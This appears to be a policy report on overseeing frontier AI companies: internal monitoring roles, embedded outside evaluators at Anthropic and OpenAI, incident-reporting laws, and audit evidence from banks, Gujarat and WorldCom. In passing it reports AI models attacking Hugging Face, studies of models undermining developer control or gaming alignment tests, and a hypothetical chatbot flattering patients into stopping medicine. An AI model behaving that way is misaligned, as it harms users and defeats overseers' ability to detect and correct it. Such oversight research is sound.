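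Despite the word "must", this rule is only one of the conditions under which a company is presumed to comply with Measure 8.1, so a company could try to show that a different arrangement also complies. Small and medium-sized firms need only give the task to one executive, and the code does not stop that person from holding other jobs. Signing the code is also voluntary. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies can meet the AI Act's requirements in other ways, and the European Commission's powers to enforce those requirements were due to begin on August 2, 2026.

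A company could also satisfy the measure without changing who reads the alerts. In the code, the monitoring role is "supporting and monitoring" the company's "processes and measures", which is different from watching live conversations. The risk owners are responsible for responding to serious incidents, and Measure 8.1 gives the monitoring executive no stop authority. In the medicine case, the head of product could run the classifier and decide whether to reverse the update, while the chief risk officer checked that a procedure for such decisions existed.

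Measures 8.2 and 8.3 may be more useful to a monitor with a current warning. Measure 8.2 says the resources companies must allocate include access to information, as well as people, money and computing power. Measure 8.3 lists signs of a healthy culture, such as risk assessment staff having enough independence and employees reporting in anonymous surveys that they feel able to raise concerns.

### Oversight at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

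Anthropic has published a lot about how warnings of catastrophic risk should reach the top of the company. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, it produces Risk Reports that cover its models' abilities, its monitoring practices and its view of the overall danger. It also plans to gather logs of all critical AI development work in one place and use AI to search them for security threats, worrying behaviour by employees or models, and training that departs from the company's published principles. Anthropic calls this "eyes on everything", though it covers only work inside the company, not customers' conversations.

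The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors, sit above management. In April, Anthropic (2026) changed the policy so that the trust can request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers, and must receive regular briefings. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that both bodies must approve a decision to go ahead when it rests partly on marginal risk, meaning the danger that Anthropic's model adds to what other companies' models already pose.

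Anthropic staff who suspect that the company has broken its policy can report it through a channel that bypasses the usual reporting line. In March 2026 Anthropic published a revised policy on reporting suspected violations and protecting the people who report them. The revised policy has more reporting channels than before and lets staff make informal inquiries first.

Anthropic has also published some of its own lapses. After the first year of its scaling policy, it listed four, including a round of tests that finished three days late and some tests that left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged that all four posed minimal risk. Publishing the list was creditable, but the company chose what to look for and then graded what it found. Schuett and Gomez's team want auditors to correct this situation.

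These arrangements give the board and the trust a way to get information without relying entirely on a product manager. They do not settle who manages the people reading flagged conversations, or whether those people can restrict a model when its product team objects. They also focus on catastrophic risk. A model that flatters patients into stopping their medicine would probably fall under Anthropic's usage rules and its research on social effects instead, so the trust's powers over Risk Reports would help little.

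Schuett describes a Responsibility and Safety Council at Google DeepMind that dealt mostly with upholding the company's ethical principles. Schuett found no public sign of a team responsible for risk as a whole, but noted that companies might have such structures without publicising them. That description dates from about 2024, and the company has since released several generations of models. At the time, Google DeepMind had also published a safety framework that committed it to pausing if its safeguards fell behind a model's abilities, but such a commitment leaves open who decides when that has happened.

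### Objections to a separate function

A separate monitoring team will know less about the model than the people who built it, as supporters of embedding monitors with the builders point out. A central store of records, like the one Anthropic plans for its internal work, would help, but it would not include what engineers never write down.

A company could hire monitors from the teams that build its models, who would bring their knowledge of those models with them. Gomez and colleagues warn that such people might end up auditing controls they had recently helped to design, and suggest a waiting period before they do. But knowledge of a particular model soon becomes outdated when new ones appear every few months, so waiting would make it less useful. The conflict matters less for second-line monitors, who could start immediately on a product they had not worked on.

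Staff may also come to see separate monitors as police. Schuett expects some researchers and executives to find auditors annoying, and to resist them actively if they fear personal liability for mistakes. He cites research on computer audits, which found that good audits need mutual trust, support from senior managers and quick answers from the people under review. Some AI companies already seem to have a divide between product and safety teams. Auditors can tolerate being unwelcome because they visit only occasionally. Second-line monitors need something from the builders almost every day, so they lose much of the benefit of independence if an engineer takes two days to answer each question.

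Automated access to evidence would mean fewer questions and so less irritation. But part of the conflict comes from the job itself, because a monitor who does it properly will sometimes ask a team to withdraw something it is proud of.

The hardest objection to answer is that the heads of product and monitoring usually report to the same chief executive, who settles their disagreements and also wants the product to succeed. Even so, with a separate monitoring function, the chief executive hears two accounts instead of one and can no longer say that nobody raised the problem. That may be enough to sway a chief executive who is undecided, but it does little if they have already chosen to go ahead.

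Internal audit tries to avoid this problem by reporting to the board, but a board may be unable to use its power. In 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly because they felt he had withheld important information. After protests inside and outside the company, some of those directors had to resign. Schuett treats the episode as a warning about how little boards may know, while admitting that nobody can tell what an audit function would have changed. Better information might have given the directors a stronger case to put to the staff, but it would not have made the staff less willing to side with Altman.

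Anthropic's policy recommends that, once AI can do most AI research, companies across the industry have controls strong enough to stop even a chief executive from getting around internal rules on using their models. Anthropic adds that it cannot promise unconditionally to follow its industry-wide recommendations on its own.

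## The case for monitors from outside the company

A separate monitoring team answers to the chief executive and internal audit answers to the board, so every reporting line inside a company ends with the same few people. If they keep quiet about a problem, employees have no routine way to report it outside the company, and those who speak out anyway must rely on whistleblower law. Supporters of external monitoring argue that only people employed elsewhere can regularly tell the public or a regulator about problems the company would rather not disclose.

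Suppose that in the medicine example the monitors do everything right and warn the board, but the board leaves the update in place until a large customer has signed a contract. A better internal reporting line would not help, because the board already knows about the problem. An outside reviewer with the right to publish could still make it known. That right may matter even if the reviewer seldom uses it, since executives gain less by waiting if they expect the problem to become public.

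A company's statement that its model is safe is also more believable if an outside reviewer who was free to contradict it has seen the evidence and agrees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) relies on a version of this argument. The company wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything, because some of its information would help attackers or is commercially sensitive. It therefore shows the information to evaluators, who publish their reasoning and conclusions.

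Outside monitors can also compare companies, because they can get access that no company would give a competitor's safety team. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access to their most capable internal models and those models' unedited written reasoning.

### What outsiders may see and say at Anthropic and OpenAI

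In September 2026, after details emerged of how OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic and OpenAI's Sam Altman both promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Anthropic announced on October 15 that six people from METR had started. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16 and listed four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. The two companies host their resident evaluators on very different terms.

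| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Company laptops, office space and internal tools, roughly matching what Anthropic's own risk assessors use | Whatever OpenAI agrees each assessment needs, such as selected models, training data and monitoring records |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information as they would with colleagues | Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone not approved in advance |
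| Scope | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices | A particular subject for each assessor |
| Payment | None for the assessment published in November, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models | None for Transluce, though OpenAI covers computing costs |
| Redaction | Narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model designs | For Transluce, intellectual property and other non-public information; for Apollo, confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
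| Publication and delay | Anthropic cannot veto publication, and METR may say whether it thinks a redaction was justified | Assessors may explain how restrictions affected their conclusions; OpenAI's protocols include disclosure periods, and Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models |

The Anthropic terms come from the company's announcement. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) quotes it at length in Ukrainian. Anthropic compared the arrangement to regulators stationing examiners inside the largest banks.

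Critics of OpenAI's programme complain mostly about access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Employees can tell evaluators about things they didn't ask about, and Slack would show what employees tell each other. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its own access is not comparable to an employee's.

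*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that also bar Apollo from publishing information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that nobody had read a certain kind of alert for a month, Apollo could publish that only with OpenAI's confirmation or records that showed it. The rule protects OpenAI from having gossip published as fact, but it also gives the company some control over the informal knowledge that makes working on site valuable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can at least say so.

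The four assessors have different jobs. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six spending four months studying whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such attempts. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding it for good results), including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed. Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, to judge the quality of some of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will help monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work, which seems fair. Its work may well make models safer, but it does less to inform the public than the other three assessors' work.

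### What a silent report is worth

A restriction on publishing also makes reassuring reports less informative. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a serious problem, and an evaluator would find and publish such a problem 80% of the time, with no false alarms. If the evaluator's report mentions no problem, the reader can lower the estimate to about 5% (0.04 ÷ 0.84). If the company could keep half of these findings out of the report, the evaluator would publish a real problem only 40% of the time, and a report that mentions no problem would lower the estimate only to about 13% (0.12 ÷ 0.92).

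Clauses that let evaluators describe their restrictions help readers interpret a report. If the evaluators state that the company removed something important, readers know not to treat silence as good news. Transluce will publish what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. The ban on Transluce publishing results about internal-only models is harder to make up for, because it will examine at least one such model and readers will learn only that it did.

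The complete Transluce report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to that committee. This is useful because board members can read the findings without relying on a manager's summary. But the most sensitive findings still go to the top of the same organisation, where the internal reporting lines already end.

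OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, which is one of seven principles described in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Delay makes sense for a security hole that attackers could use as soon as they read about it, but less sense for a model that flatters patients, who could protect themselves if they knew.

### METR and Anthropic's risk reports

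METR's work at Anthropic is the best evidence so far of what outsiders can add. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and judged it more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR, which read both versions, calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator pointed to a speed-up of 1.97 times. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

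METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of July 15 was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Anthropic's public version was therefore literally true on its central estimate, but it understated how close the company might be to that threshold. An internal auditor could have noticed the same gap between the two versions but could not have told the public about it.

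On the same day, METR published its own estimate of the acceleration. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the method. Between August 12 and October 29, a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time employees worked inside Anthropic, conducted about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and use of AI. The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

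The main measure, a combined index of test scores, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR said it would not be surprised if the true overall figure were nearer 1.3 or 3, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. AP (2026) reported the central finding that day, so it reached people who don't read risk reports.

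Readers could not check much of METR's assessment for themselves. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." This worry is reasonable, because a description of how one laboratory doubled its speed would help others do the same. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

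According to the November reviews, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which is much broader than the categories in the October announcement. This may be because METR started work in August, before the announcement. Its next report should show whether the narrower terms apply in practice. Redactions mattered little in METR's report on the four companies earlier in the year, apart from exceptions it noted. Deeper access seems to give evaluators more evidence, but also more information that they cannot publish.

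In an earlier review, in May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report had mistakenly counted one missing answer as a "no" when summarising a staff survey. METR thought the survey was weak evidence about overall risk anyway, because it had too few respondents and its questions were too coarse. Based on the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low, but it accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. METR also wrote a second review to match changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report, so outside criticism seems to have improved at least the document.

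### How much assurance a review can give

Readers learn little from an announcement that outsiders have reviewed a company unless they know how thorough the review was. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to make this clear. They run from AAL-1, a time-limited audit of particular systems, to AAL-4, continuous checking that should work even if the company tries to deceive its auditors. At each higher level, auditors get deeper access and take less on trust. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for all developers of the most advanced models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

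The higher levels of the scale depend less on a company's willingness to cooperate. At the bottom, an auditor might check a sample of chat logs that the company provides. To rule out deception, the auditor would also need evidence that the sample came from the real product and that nobody had removed the worst conversations. Transluce's six-week pilot, in which OpenAI chooses the access, seems to belong near the bottom. METR's access at Anthropic is deeper, but Anthropic still supplies the data.

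In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra doubts that anyone is ready to audit the largest risks, because companies do not make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. A model may do well on an alignment test because its training taught it to pass such tests. If experts do not yet agree on what good evidence looks like, Cotra would rather have it in public, where they can argue about it, than have a few evaluators judge it in private. This is a stronger objection to redaction than the usual complaint about secrecy. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

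Cotra's doubts apply less to ordinary product harm. An auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot tells patients to stop taking their medicine can have doctors read a sample of its answers. People will still disagree about borderline answers, but the method is familiar.

### Connecting what different organisations know

METR's reviews and OpenAI's four assessments mostly examine models, training and the companies' own claims, and hardly cover how the public uses a product day to day. Apollo will look for misbehaviour in models that OpenAI uses internally, and METR will study a training run. Neither job involves reading the conversations in which a chatbot agrees with someone who has stopped taking a medicine.

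*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) proposes that governments help connect the information that different organisations hold. Linking a particular use of AI to its effects requires combining these records.

In the medicine example, the developer might see the model agree with patients more often after the update. A company running a health app on that model might see more users stop logging their doses. Hospitals might see more admissions for conditions that the medicine normally controls. Each change could have several innocent explanations, but if all three began in the week of the update, and mainly among the app's users, a shared cause would be much more likely.

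A government is better placed than a nonprofit to arrange this, since it can require companies to provide data and can protect medical records by law. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop draw on other industries' systems for sharing information to suggest specific data that governments could collect. But connecting the records would take time, and ordinary changes in hospital admissions might hide a rare harm. The method suits slow, widespread effects better than faults that need an urgent fix.

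### Incidents that companies must report

Regulators are the only outsiders who can demand information without a company's consent. Three laws require developers of the most advanced models to report certain incidents, although New York's has not yet taken effect.

| Law | Who must report | Deadline | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ training operations | The Act says "without undue delay"; the code sets limits of 2 to 15 days | August 2, 2025, with enforcement by the European Commission from August 2, 2026 |
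| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 1, 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of models above the same 10²⁶ threshold, chiefly those with annual revenue over $500 million | 72 hours | January 1, 2027 |

A company that has signed the EU code must send a first report within 2 days if its model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. It must then send updates until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

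California's list of "critical safety incidents" is narrower. It covers the deceptive behaviour described earlier, harm from a catastrophic risk, and unauthorised access to a model's weights or loss of control of a model, if either causes death or injury. A catastrophic risk is one that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

If one patient died after a chatbot encouraged them to stop taking a medicine, the company might have 10 days to report the death to the EU authorities and no duty to report it in California. No one would have lost control of the model, and one death is far below the catastrophic threshold. New York would not add a duty to report, since it uses California's definition.

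All the deadlines also depend on what happens inside the company. The EU code's deadline runs from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved in an incident, California's from when the developer discovers the incident, and New York's from when the developer determines that one has occurred. A company with poor monitoring may never reach that point, and a company whose managers keep asking for more data can delay it. A duty to report to outsiders therefore gives regulators little early warning unless internal monitors first notice and understand the problem.

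California partly addresses this by letting the public, as well as developers, report critical safety incidents to its Office of Emergency Services. A relative or an outside researcher can alert the state without waiting for the company. But the reports go to officials, and the law provides only for annual summaries, without names, starting in 2027, so other companies' customers may not learn which product was involved.

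### Whether outsiders can do the job

Companies can usually decide how much their evaluators see and for how long. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is not independent enough, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners is weakest on the question of authority. A bank cannot dismiss its examiners because it dislikes their questions, while the companies in METR's pilot earlier in 2026 could withdraw at any time. They could also see a draft of the report a week before publication.

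Supporters can answer that expelling METR would make the news and embarrass the company after so public a promise. This probably protects evaluators from open expulsion, but it does little to stop a company from replying more slowly, or from letting an agreement expire and offering a narrower one.

It helps if evaluators take no payment from the companies they evaluate, and an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat gives good reason to care about who pays. But evaluators can depend on a company in other ways. They need access to its models to write their reports, and they may want to be invited back. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre which also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to step aside under the standards for financial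 auditors. Applying those standards strictly would also exclude many of the people who understand the subject, because the field is small. METR's ties have not stopped it from criticising Anthropic, though nobody outside can know what it might have written without them.

External reviews also take a long time. METR's assessment appeared 85 days after its team started work. If a review of that length had been the only way to find a fault that caused 10 serious conversations a day, there would have been 850 by publication, though METR was not looking for a live fault. The review of the August report came out 113 days after the date of the models it covered, about as long as the usual gap between major releases. METR's two and a half full-time staff also could not have kept up with a busy product, since sorting a single chatbot's daily alerts took six or seven people in the earlier example.

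Outside evaluators also make mistakes, and each one with access to secrets is another possible target for thieves. In August, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. In March, attackers stole a key for using public AI models and ran up substantial charges. In May, others probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

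Anthropic and OpenAI reduce the danger by having evaluators work on site with company equipment. This keeps logs and unreleased models off the evaluators' own computers. It also means the evaluators work on machines that the company they are checking owns and can switch off.

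## Does a separate reporting line bring out more bad news? Evidence from auditors and banks

Internal auditors have faced the same problem as AI model monitors for decades. A company pays them to examine what its managers do and to report things that those managers would rather keep quiet. The profession tries to solve this by having auditors report to the board. Researchers have tested whether this makes auditors more willing to report bad news, and in one experiment it made them less willing. Studies of risk officers at banks and of pollution auditors in India are more encouraging, but they changed or measured several things at once, which makes the effect of the reporting line hard to isolate.

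### What the auditors' rule requires

Under the Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), the chief auditor reports functionally to the board. The board approves the audit plan and budget, and should meet the chief auditor at least once a year without managers present. The accounting firm Plante Moran (2024) explains that if the chief auditor also reports administratively to an executive, the board should keep in regular, direct contact with the chief auditor.

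The Institute prefers that the chief auditor report to the chief executive, whose backing gives the auditor enough standing to challenge other managers. In one of its examples, the chief auditor reports to the finance chief and also audits the treasury department, which the finance chief runs. This may impair the auditor's independence. Managers may also impair it by pressing for changes to a finding, withholding records or cutting the audit budget too far.

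When a chief auditor temporarily takes on work outside auditing, an independent outsider must check that work during the assignment and for 12 months afterwards. Under this rule, an auditor who had spent a few months running a chatbot's filters could not audit them until a year after handing them back.

The standards leave managers some influence over the chief auditor's pay. The board authorises a dismissal, but senior management handles the chief auditor's appraisal and salary, with only "input" from the board. Managers also put pressure on auditors more directly. In a survey of 494 North American chief auditors, reported in FM magazine's *“Pervasive” pressure challenges internal audit’s objectivity* (2015), more than half said that someone had told them at least once to leave out or change an important finding, and 49% had received an instruction not to audit a high-risk area. "At least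 once" can cover a whole career, so the survey shows that such pressure is widespread but not how often it works.

### When auditors fear the audit committee

In *Internal audit reporting lines, fraud risk decomposition, and assessments of fraud risk*, Norman, Rose and Rose (2010) asked 172 experienced internal auditors to assess the risk of fraud. The researchers varied how high the risk was and whether the assessment went to management or to the audit committee, the group of directors that oversees a company's accounts and auditors.

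Auditors who had to report a high risk to the committee felt more personally threatened than those who reported it to management. They responded by rating the risk lower, the opposite of what supporters of the rule would have predicted.

A likely reason is that telling the committee has bigger consequences. A manager who hears that fraud is likely may look into it quietly, but directors may open an investigation and ask the auditor to prove the suspicion. The auditor must then keep working with the managers who were suspected. As in the earlier example of credits and penalties for escalating, a new reporting line doesn't help if it makes the consequences of a mistake worse for the auditor.

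The auditors in the experiment could not lose their jobs over the case, and a real threat might have affected their judgment more, in either direction. The experiment also measured how high they rated a risk, not whether they would have found a fraud.

Later experiments produced mixed results. Boyle (2012), in *The Effects of Internal Audit Report Type and Reporting Relationship*, asked practising auditors to rate the risks of fraud and of weak controls. Gramling and Schneider (2018), in *Effects of reporting relationship and type of internal control deficiency*, asked whether a fault in a company's controls was serious enough to count as a "material weakness".

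Two other experiments included auditors' career paths as a factor. Some companies use internal audit as a training ground, where people spend a few years before moving into management. Hoos, Messier and colleagues (2018), in *An experimental investigation of the interaction effect of management training ground*, asked 79 auditors from the gambling industry to assess a large investment on which management and the audit committee wanted different answers. Chacko (2020), in *The Effects of Internal Audit Management Training Ground and Reporting Relationships*, compared career auditors with trainees who reported either to the audit committee's chair or to the chief financial officer.

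| Experiment | What happened |
|---|---|
| Norman and colleagues | Auditors rated fraud risk lower when they reported to the committee |
| Boyle | Auditors rated the risk of weak controls higher when the chief auditor reported mainly to the committee's chair; the difference for fraud was only marginally significant |
| Gramling and Schneider | Auditors were somewhat less likely to call a faulty process a material weakness when management had the main influence over them |
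| Hoos and colleagues | The reporting line changed risk ratings only where audit was a route into management; there, auditors who reported to management leaned towards its wishes |
| Chacko | Career auditors and trainees gave similar ratings, and the reporting line did not change that |

The results are too mixed to show that a reporting line to the board will bring out much more bad news by itself. Hoos and colleagues were surprised to find that auditors recommended the investment more strongly to the committee than to management, although management was the side that wanted it.

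Gramling and Schneider's other findings may explain some of the disagreement. The auditors they studied were less willing to report a material weakness when the problem was a poor example set by the company's leaders than when it was a faulty process. They also found that auditors under the committee's control may under-report problems with the committee. So moving the reporting line may mainly change whose problems auditors under-report. Monitors who answered to an AI company's chief executive might freely report a delay caused by a product manager, but hesitate to report one the chief executive had ordered.

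The training-ground result is relevant to AI companies because a monitoring job can lead to a job building models. A monitor who hopes to join the research team next year has a reason to please its leader, even if someone else appraises the monitor's work this year. Moving control of promotions to the board might not solve this. Hoos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Rose, Rose and Norman (2013), in which giving the audit committee more power over promotions also made auditors less objective.

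Boyle also varied what the auditors' department would publish. Auditors rated fraud risk higher when the department was going to assure the public that controls worked than when it would only describe its activities or publish nothing. People who sign a reassuring statement presumably worry more about being wrong. This favours having an AI company's monitors put their names to a public conclusion, although an auditor who reads about a hypothetical report has much less at stake than one who signs a real report.

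### Independence needs competence

*Internal Audit Quality and Financial Reporting Quality* (Abbott, Daugherty and colleagues, 2016) presents evidence that an internal audit department effectively monitors the quality of a company's financial reporting only when it is both competent and independent.

Some invented figures show why the effects of auditors' competence and independence might depend on each other. Suppose competent auditors find 90% of serious errors and weak ones find 30%. Suppose also that independent auditors report 90% of the errors they find, and auditors who aren't independent report 30%.

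| Share of serious errors that auditors report | Not independent | Independent |
|---|---|---|
| Weak auditors | 9% | 27% |
| Competent auditors | 27% | 81% |

Independence brings out another 18 errors in every 100 when auditors are weak, and another 54 when they are competent. An AI company could move from the bottom left of this table to the top right and gain nothing if putting its monitors in a separate department cut them off from the people who understood the model.

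Companies that want accurate accounts probably hire good auditors and don't interfere with their work, so Abbott and colleagues' result does not prove that either caused the better reporting. Other research on company accounts has the same problem. *CEO involvement in selecting CAE, internal audit competency and independence* found high-quality reporting only where the chief executive had no part in appointing the chief auditor. The Institute's standards allow such involvement by letting senior management advise the board on the appointment.

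Results like these can also change with the sample. *Internal audit function, board quality and financial reporting quality* used abnormal accruals to measure reporting quality in Malaysian companies. Abnormal accruals are the part of a company's profit that has not yet arrived in cash and that its ordinary business does not explain. A high figure can mean that managers have manipulated the accounts. At first, companies with better internal audit seemed to have higher abnormal accruals. When the researchers left out companies that outsourced their audits or had political connections, the relationship reversed, and the audit department's independence was one of the features associated with lower abnormal accruals.

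### Banks with powerful risk officers

*The Role of Risk Management in Corporate Governance* (Ellul, 2015) reviews research on banks after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, which many people blamed on poor governance and risk management. Researchers could use the crisis as a rough test because banks had organised their risk departments differently beforehand and some then lost far more than others.

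*Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2010) scored the 74 largest listed companies that own American banks on how strong and independent their risk management was. A company scored higher if, for example, its chief risk officer was among its best-paid executives or its board's risk committee met often. The paper compared these scores with tail risk, the danger of very large losses. One way to measure tail risk is the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5% of trading days.

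The 2013 *Journal of Finance* version of *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* reports that companies with higher scores before the crisis had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and better returns during it. It also reports that, from 1995 to 2010, companies with a higher score in one year tended to have lower tail risk and a higher return on assets the next.

The index combines independence with the risk officer's pay and seniority and the committee's activity, so it cannot isolate the effect of independence. A bank could score well because its risk officer was powerful, even if that officer answered to the chief executive.

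*Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) examines reporting lines more directly. It covers up to 372 American banks and compares those whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board with those whose risk officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. Banks where the risk officer reported directly to the board had higher share returns and higher profit relative to shareholders' equity during the crisis.

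Both studies face the objection that careful banks may choose powerful risk officers and also avoid dangerous loans. A reporting line to the board could then appear to reduce losses even if it had no effect. Suppose that 50 of 100 banks are careful and 50 are reckless. In a crisis, the careful banks lose 20% of their value and the reckless ones lose 50%, whatever their reporting lines. But the risk officer reports to the board at 40 of the careful banks and only 10 of the reckless ones.

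| Risk officer reports to | Careful banks | Reckless banks | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The board | 40 | 10 | 26% |
| The chief executive | 10 | 40 | 44% |

In this example, the banks with a reporting line to the board lose 18 percentage points less, even though the line has no effect on losses. A regulator who forced the other 50 banks to add one would not reduce their losses.

Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing banks of similar size, profitability and riskiness, and by measuring the reporting line before the losses. Aebi and colleagues also found that standard signs of good governance, such as independent directors, mostly did not predict which banks did better. This is some evidence against the idea that well-run banks do everything well. But banks could still differ in a more specific way. For example, a chief executive who dislikes risk might both appoint a strong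 risk officer and buy fewer mortgages.

*Risk governance*, a later study of American bank holding companies, examined practices that banks adopted after regulators intervened. Banks whose boards decided in advance how much risk to accept performed better. Setting such a limit is closer to Google's error budgets than to a separate reporting line. Pressure from regulators gave the banks less choice about adopting the practices, but they still differed in how seriously they took them.

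### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat. A lottery decided which auditing arrangement each plant got, so careful plants could not choose the better one. Under the state's existing system, each plant chose and paid an outside auditor to measure its pollution, and an auditor who reported too much could expect to lose the customer.

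The existing audit system had largely stopped working. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (fine dust and soot), when 59% actually did, according to Duflo and colleagues' summary of the research. Many of the reported readings fell just below the limit.

The regulator therefore learned almost nothing from a clean report. Of 100 plants, 59 were over the limit, but auditors failed only seven. If all seven were over the limit, so were 52 of the 93 that passed. A clean report then lowered the chance that a plant was breaking the rule only from 59% to 56%.

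For about half of the plants, the researchers changed the auditors' incentives. They assigned auditors to plants at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate readings. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, probably because they could no longer rely on a favorable report.

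This is the strongest evidence here that auditors' incentives affect what they report, but it doesn't show that independence alone made them honest. They may have reported honestly because the plant no longer chose them, because it no longer paid them, or because someone might repeat the measurement and catch a lie. Each change might also work only alongside the others. Random assignment would help less if the plant could still withhold the fee, and repeating measurements would help less if nobody could punish auditors caught lying.

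The experiment compared plants under the old system with plants under the new one, which made three changes at once, so it cannot separate their effects. Doing that would take eight groups of plants (2 × 2 × 2), one for each combination of old and new arrangements. A company that copied only the payment rule could not expect the same improvement.

METR's unpaid work at Anthropic and Transluce's at OpenAI mainly copy that rule, since each company chose its own evaluators and no independent team repeats their tests. Under a system closer to Gujarat's, a regulator or a shared fund would assign evaluators to companies, and a second team would redo a sample of the work. Random assignment would be awkward while so few organisations know how to evaluate the most advanced models.

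### How WorldCom's auditors got past the finance chief

In 2002, internal auditors at WorldCom, an American telephone company, exposed one of the largest accounting frauds in history, even though the Institute's present standards would count their reporting line as a threat to their independence. Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers (2003) examined the case in *Report of Investigation*, written for a committee of the company's board.

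From 1999 to 2002, WorldCom's accountants made more than $9 billion of false or unsupported entries under the direction of Scott Sullivan, the chief financial officer. From 2001, their main method was to record billions of dollars of everyday costs, the fees WorldCom paid to carry calls over other companies' lines, as investment. These fees should have reduced profits at once, but recording them as investment spread the cost over later years and made current profits look higher.

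Cynthia Cooper, the head of internal audit, reported to Sullivan for many purposes. Until early 2002 her department examined operations and left the accounts to an outside firm, Arthur Andersen. The department had one auditor for every 3,111 employees, compared with one for every 1,639 at other telecommunications companies. The board's audit committee met for only three to five hours a year. Management chose the head of internal audit, subject to the committee's review and agreement.

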